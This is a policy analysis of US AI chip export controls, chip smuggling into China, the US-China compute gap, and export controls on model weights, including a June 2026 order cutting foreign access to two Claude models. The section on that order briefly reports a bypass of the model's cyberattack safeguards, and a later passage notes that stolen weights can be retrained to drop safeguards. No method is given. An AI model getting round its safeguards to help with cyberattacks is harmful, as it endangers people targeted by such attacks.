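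Five countries have a separate licence requirement because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement does not apply to buyers with an American parent company, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. One reason for the exemption is that BIS can punish an American parent much more easily than a foreign one, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. The rule on Chinese tenants still applies to them.

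Malaysia and Singapore went on the list even though Malaysia had introduced its own permit for exporting American AI chips in July 2025 and Singapore was a founding partner in Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply chains. The commerce secretary can add other countries, and BIS threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system for those that tolerate evasion.

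The rule also makes it harder for factories to treat an advanced processor as an ordinary one. BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to rebut this presumption. Another Chinese company had earlier ordered large numbers of processors from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's AI chips.

Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. It kept an exception for companies that make the chips and the worldwide reach of American law over chips produced abroad. The tiers did not disappear completely:

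| Destination | Diffusion Rule | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No licence | No licence |
| Poland, India | Country cap | No licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore | Country cap | Licence, unless the buyer has an American parent |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Country cap | Licence, with no cap |
| China | Presumption of denial | Case by case for chips up to about the H200; presumption of denial above |

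In every row, a licence is now also required if the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The new system depends less on how many chips a country has and more on who uses them. This removes the insult to Poland and India, but it also means the United States no longer tries to decide where the world's largest AI models are trained.

### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. In the most cited estimate, published in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports of individual smuggling operations and had to estimate how many others went unreported. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the study shows that smuggling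 is substantial but leaves its importance uncertain.

The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, The New York Times found vendors in Shenzhen who described deals for hundreds or thousands of chips. Sellers may exaggerate, and one shipment can appear in several traders' accounts.

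Court cases are more reliable but cover far less. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips.

Trade figures can be a very misleading alternative. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, which led many people to suspect smuggling on a huge scale. Goods shipped there accounted for less than 2% of its revenue. Most of the rest came from international companies that used Singapore for invoicing but received the goods elsewhere, though some of those goods may also have been smuggled.

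All these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was legal until November 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, to its list of restricted firms, along with six other Southeast Asian companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that officials had paused their investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed the listing for months. If the reports are right, officials were held back less by a lack of evidence than by reluctance to act on it. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

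The controls still have some effect despite smuggling. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an analyst who thinks they work because they make chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. Smuggled chips also come without a warranty or official repairs, which matters when thousands of them have to run together for months.

### The compute gap

The gap between American and Chinese computing power is large. David Feith, in a text that the Hudson Institute published in 2026, puts Nvidia's best chip at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has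 plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's use more energy for the same work.

Neither comparison measures the two countries' total compute. A country short of chips might spread them over many sites, and Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. Rhodium Group (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms and projects the ratio to 2030 under two American policies.

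| American policy | Ratio in 2030 if China struggles to expand chip production | Ratio in 2030 if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict: strong enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more H200 sales | 17 | 5 |

Under the strict policy, the gap in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is more likely than either, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing.

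If American policy has no influence on China's chip industry, strict controls produce the better ratio in both columns, and their advantage is much larger where China struggles. But opponents of the controls argue that strictness makes China succeed. If they are entirely right, the choice is between strict controls with Chinese success and looser controls with Chinese failure, and the ratio is 5 in both cases. The value of the controls therefore depends heavily on how much they speed up Chinese production, which the scenarios take as given.

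It also depends on how much a lead in AI matters. Rhodium describes a dispute about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage soon, so delaying China by a few years could settle the contest. Nvidia and its allies expect a more gradual effect, which would make a temporary lead matter less and the lost sales matter more.

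### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and invest much more in American innovation. An April 2025 CSIS study of the limits of chip controls uses Huawei as its example. After the United States cut the company off from American technology in 2019, Huawei set out to replace its American suppliers and made rapid progress, though many people had expected it to decline for good. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70%.

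The usual reply is that China already wanted technological self-reliance. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) describes it as a long-standing Communist Party doctrine that predates the chip controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which disagrees with the other CSIS studies, gives examples from makers of chipmaking machines. A state fund bought a stake in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the American rules. The study also cites a Bernstein Research analysis to show that China made its greatest progress in areas with no export controls.

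These dates show that the controls did not create the policy, but the controls could still have affected it. Such an industry needs customers as well as money for domestic suppliers, and before 2022 a Chinese chip factory had little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese machine when it could buy a better American one. The controls stopped advanced factories from buying the American machines. Bernstein's comparison also has a weakness, because governments tend to control the most difficult technologies, where anyone's progress would be slow.

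Both sides could be right about different products. Controls may have helped Naura and AMEC win customers for machines that China was close to mastering, while doing little to speed up China's development of an equivalent to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Small teams proved able to develop uranium centrifuges, and Huawei's progress in designing chips looks somewhat similar. Producing those chips in Nvidia's quantities is a different task, and the gap in output that Epoch AI describes suggests that four years of controls have so far deprived China of more computing power than they have helped it to build.

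## Export controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The chip rules restrict the hardware used to make an AI model but not the finished model, which consists of its weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Control lists suit model weights poorly. Unlike the theft of chips, copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Lists also usually exempt published information, as they did with public-domain encryption code, so a developer can free a model from control by posting it online.

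### When a model counts as exported

A company in San Francisco that sends an unpublished model's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt is exporting them, just as if it had mailed a blueprint there. It needs a licence only if the weights are on the control list or another rule bars the recipient or the use. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone in Frankfurt may download them.

If the weights are controlled, giving a French engineer in a San Francisco office access to them is probably an export to France, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It would not be an export if the engineer were a lawful permanent resident of the US.

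It is disputed whether export controls apply when a customer abroad uses a model as a service, sending prompts and receiving text while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

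The text the customer receives might itself be an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that "technology" in the regulations includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building controlled cyberattack software might qualify, even if the model that wrote them is not on any control list.

### The entry for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, created 4E091, the only entry for model weights on the American control list. Covington (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the non-public weights of certain advanced models. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, five times the computation used for GPT-4. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at half speed would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The AI researcher Christopher Kanan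 criticised the threshold as misguided in a public comment.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains a broad exception for companies from the United States and 18 allies. They could receive controlled weights without a licence, even in a third country such as India, if they stored them in a secure enough building. The exception did not apply in China or the other embargoed countries.

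The security conditions required operators to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If the limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that takes prompts and returns answers. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second (10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds), far slower than an ordinary home connection.

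The entry also covered models trained abroad. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold on American chips in Paris, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights, or a modified version of them, to a Brazilian company. But Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the entry did not cover weights that were freely available to the public. The French company could therefore have published its weights without a licence.

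### How an open release would have moved the threshold

BIS did not want to restrict American companies from exporting models that were no better than what anyone could download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the clause that dealt with this. The entry did not cover a model if its developer had used fewer operations than it took to train the most advanced published model. The threshold was therefore the larger of two numbers:

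threshold = max(10²⁶, operations used to train the most advanced published model)

Imagine three unpublished models, A, B and C, which took 1.5 × 10²⁶, 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations to train.

| Most advanced published model | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | No licence | No licence | Licence |

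The first row resembles the situation in January 2025, when one of the largest published models was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a Chinese laboratory had then published a model at 3 × 10²⁶, A would no longer have required a licence. The threshold could only rise, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

However, the clause counted training operations rather than ability, and strong open models can be trained with relatively few operations. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by a common rule of thumb that multiplies six by the weights active at each step and the amount of training text (6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion). OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b that August after about 2.1 million chip-hours of training, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran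 at half their peak speed. The French company Mistral trained its Large 3, published in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. None of these releases would have moved the threshold, so American companies could have needed licences for unpublished models that were no more capable than a free Chinese one.

The clause would also have been awkward to apply. Developers often don't reveal how much computation they used, so a company might not have known where the threshold was. It could have classified its own model, sought a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute or the Department of Energy, or asked BIS for a ruling.

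### An order against foreign users

Nobody had to apply for a licence under 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, because BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025. A year later, the US government used a different power to restrict access to two models by nationality.

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two products used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality,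 so it shut off both products for everyone within hours.

The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

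Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a provision on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but it barred foreigners of every nationality.

The order also treated using a model as exporting it. An essay in Harvard Law Review questions this, because BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not release it. Commerce could answer that customers can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies, a method called distillation. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version. American law does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States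 the runnable version as an export, even though such reconstruction is possible. The comparison probably understates the risk, since Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that criticism was mounting as the White House pushed to limit both companies' latest models. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the Anthropic order on 30 June after a review. No court had ruled on whether using a model is an export. Foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut off their access in a single evening, which may encourage rival models more than any limit on chips.

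### The repeal of November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed 4E091, the entry covering the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, from the control list, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS described the repeal as formalising its decision of May 2025, when it said that the Diffusion Rule as a whole "stifled American innovation". That general objection does not explain why these weights should be exported freely.

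An American developer can now send the weights of its best model to a local company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless another rule bars the recipient or the use. However, exporting the chips to run the model there does require a licence.

### What the European and Wassenaar lists catch

Outside the United States, governments mostly have to fit AI models into control-list entries written for other goods. In a 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that lists based on Wassenaar's can cover a model as software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, or as technology if it is "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance.

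Suppose a Swedish company trains a model to recognise submarines in the signals from a controlled sonar system. The weights would probably need a licence. The training recordings may need one too, because they are labelled by type of submarine, which shows their purpose. The basic learning algorithm would normally be exempt because it has many other uses. Military models are often easier to classify than one might expect, since many arms manufacturers prepare their own training data.

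Governments can also use catch-all controls to require a licence for an unlisted model if it is intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is not under such an embargo, so the military-user test would not cover a general-purpose model for the Chinese army, although national rules can be stricter.

The lists therefore do not cover most general-purpose models or anything already published. Brockmann warns that controlling all widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Governments also disagree on what "specially designed" means. They depend on audits and digital forensics to detect illegal transfers, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. CSIS had earlier noted that Wassenaar did not control AI systems that find security flaws, the ability at issue in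 the American order of June 2026.

Brockmann suggests new list entries for particular sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, along with clearer guidance and wider controls on military users. A new Wassenaar entry would need Russia's consent, so the guidance and the controls on users are more realistic. None of these measures would cover a general model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, which was one of the dangers that prompted the Diffusion Rule.

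### Are weights like a bomb design?

A bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya centrifuges and a weapon design, but Libya never produced either material and eventually handed over the design. Nuclear inspectors can therefore concentrate on the materials, and the regime can still work after a design leaks.

Someone who steals weights needs hardware to run them, but far less than the developer used to train them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train and runs on a single H100 chip. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and would fit in a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory. Training a model of that size with enough compute to reach the 4E091 threshold would occupy 20,000 H100s for months. Even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues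 drafted would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, which is enough to run this model.

In this respect, weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design. Someone who has the weights can also copy them and retrain the model to drop its safeguards, which a customer who only accesses the model as a service cannot easily do.

Serving a large model to many people still takes many chips. If one eight-chip server produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and 100 million people each use 5,000 tokens a day, they need about 5.8 million tokens a second. That requires 2,900 servers, or about 23,000 chips, as many as in the cluster that trained the model. A country with stolen weights but few chips could not use the model across its economy or run very large numbers of AI agents for its army.

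Chip controls therefore limit the damage if a rival such as China steals the weights, because the rival needs to use the model on a large scale. They offer almost no protection against a small group that wants help with one attack, since a single server might be enough to run the model.

### Should governments license weights?

The strongest reason to control unpublished weights is that only a few companies have leading ones, so a regulator knows whom to supervise. By requiring a licence, the regulator can demand good security before a company sends the weights abroad. A security failure is also unusually damaging, because a single theft gives the thief the result of months of computing that chip controls may have prevented them from doing themselves.

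The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is too sweeping for unpublished weights, which sit in a limited number of data centres that officials could inspect. But licensing does not stop theft. Most of the protection in 4E091 came from its security standards, which an export rule imposes only on weights that cross a border, although a copy stolen in California is just as useful to a spy. A domestic security law would protect weights whether or not they are exported.

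Rozenshtein warns that a strict control on weights could lock out some of the foreign researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model, and in the long run could drive foreign talent away from American laboratories.

Published weights are harder to regulate. An August 2026 industry letter from Microsoft (2026) argues that open models expand access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. A ban on publishing weights would also invite a First Amendment challenge, as the encryption rules did, and would do little about models that Chinese companies publish.

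The US government has so far not restricted open-weight models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework was voluntary and exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering whether to include them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had earlier advised collecting evidence on open models and comparing it with set risk thresholds before changing policy.

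That approach avoids banning harmless models, but the evidence may come too late. The government could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. It could not have withdrawn a model with published weights, so officials would have to act before such a model's release, when they know least about how people will use it.
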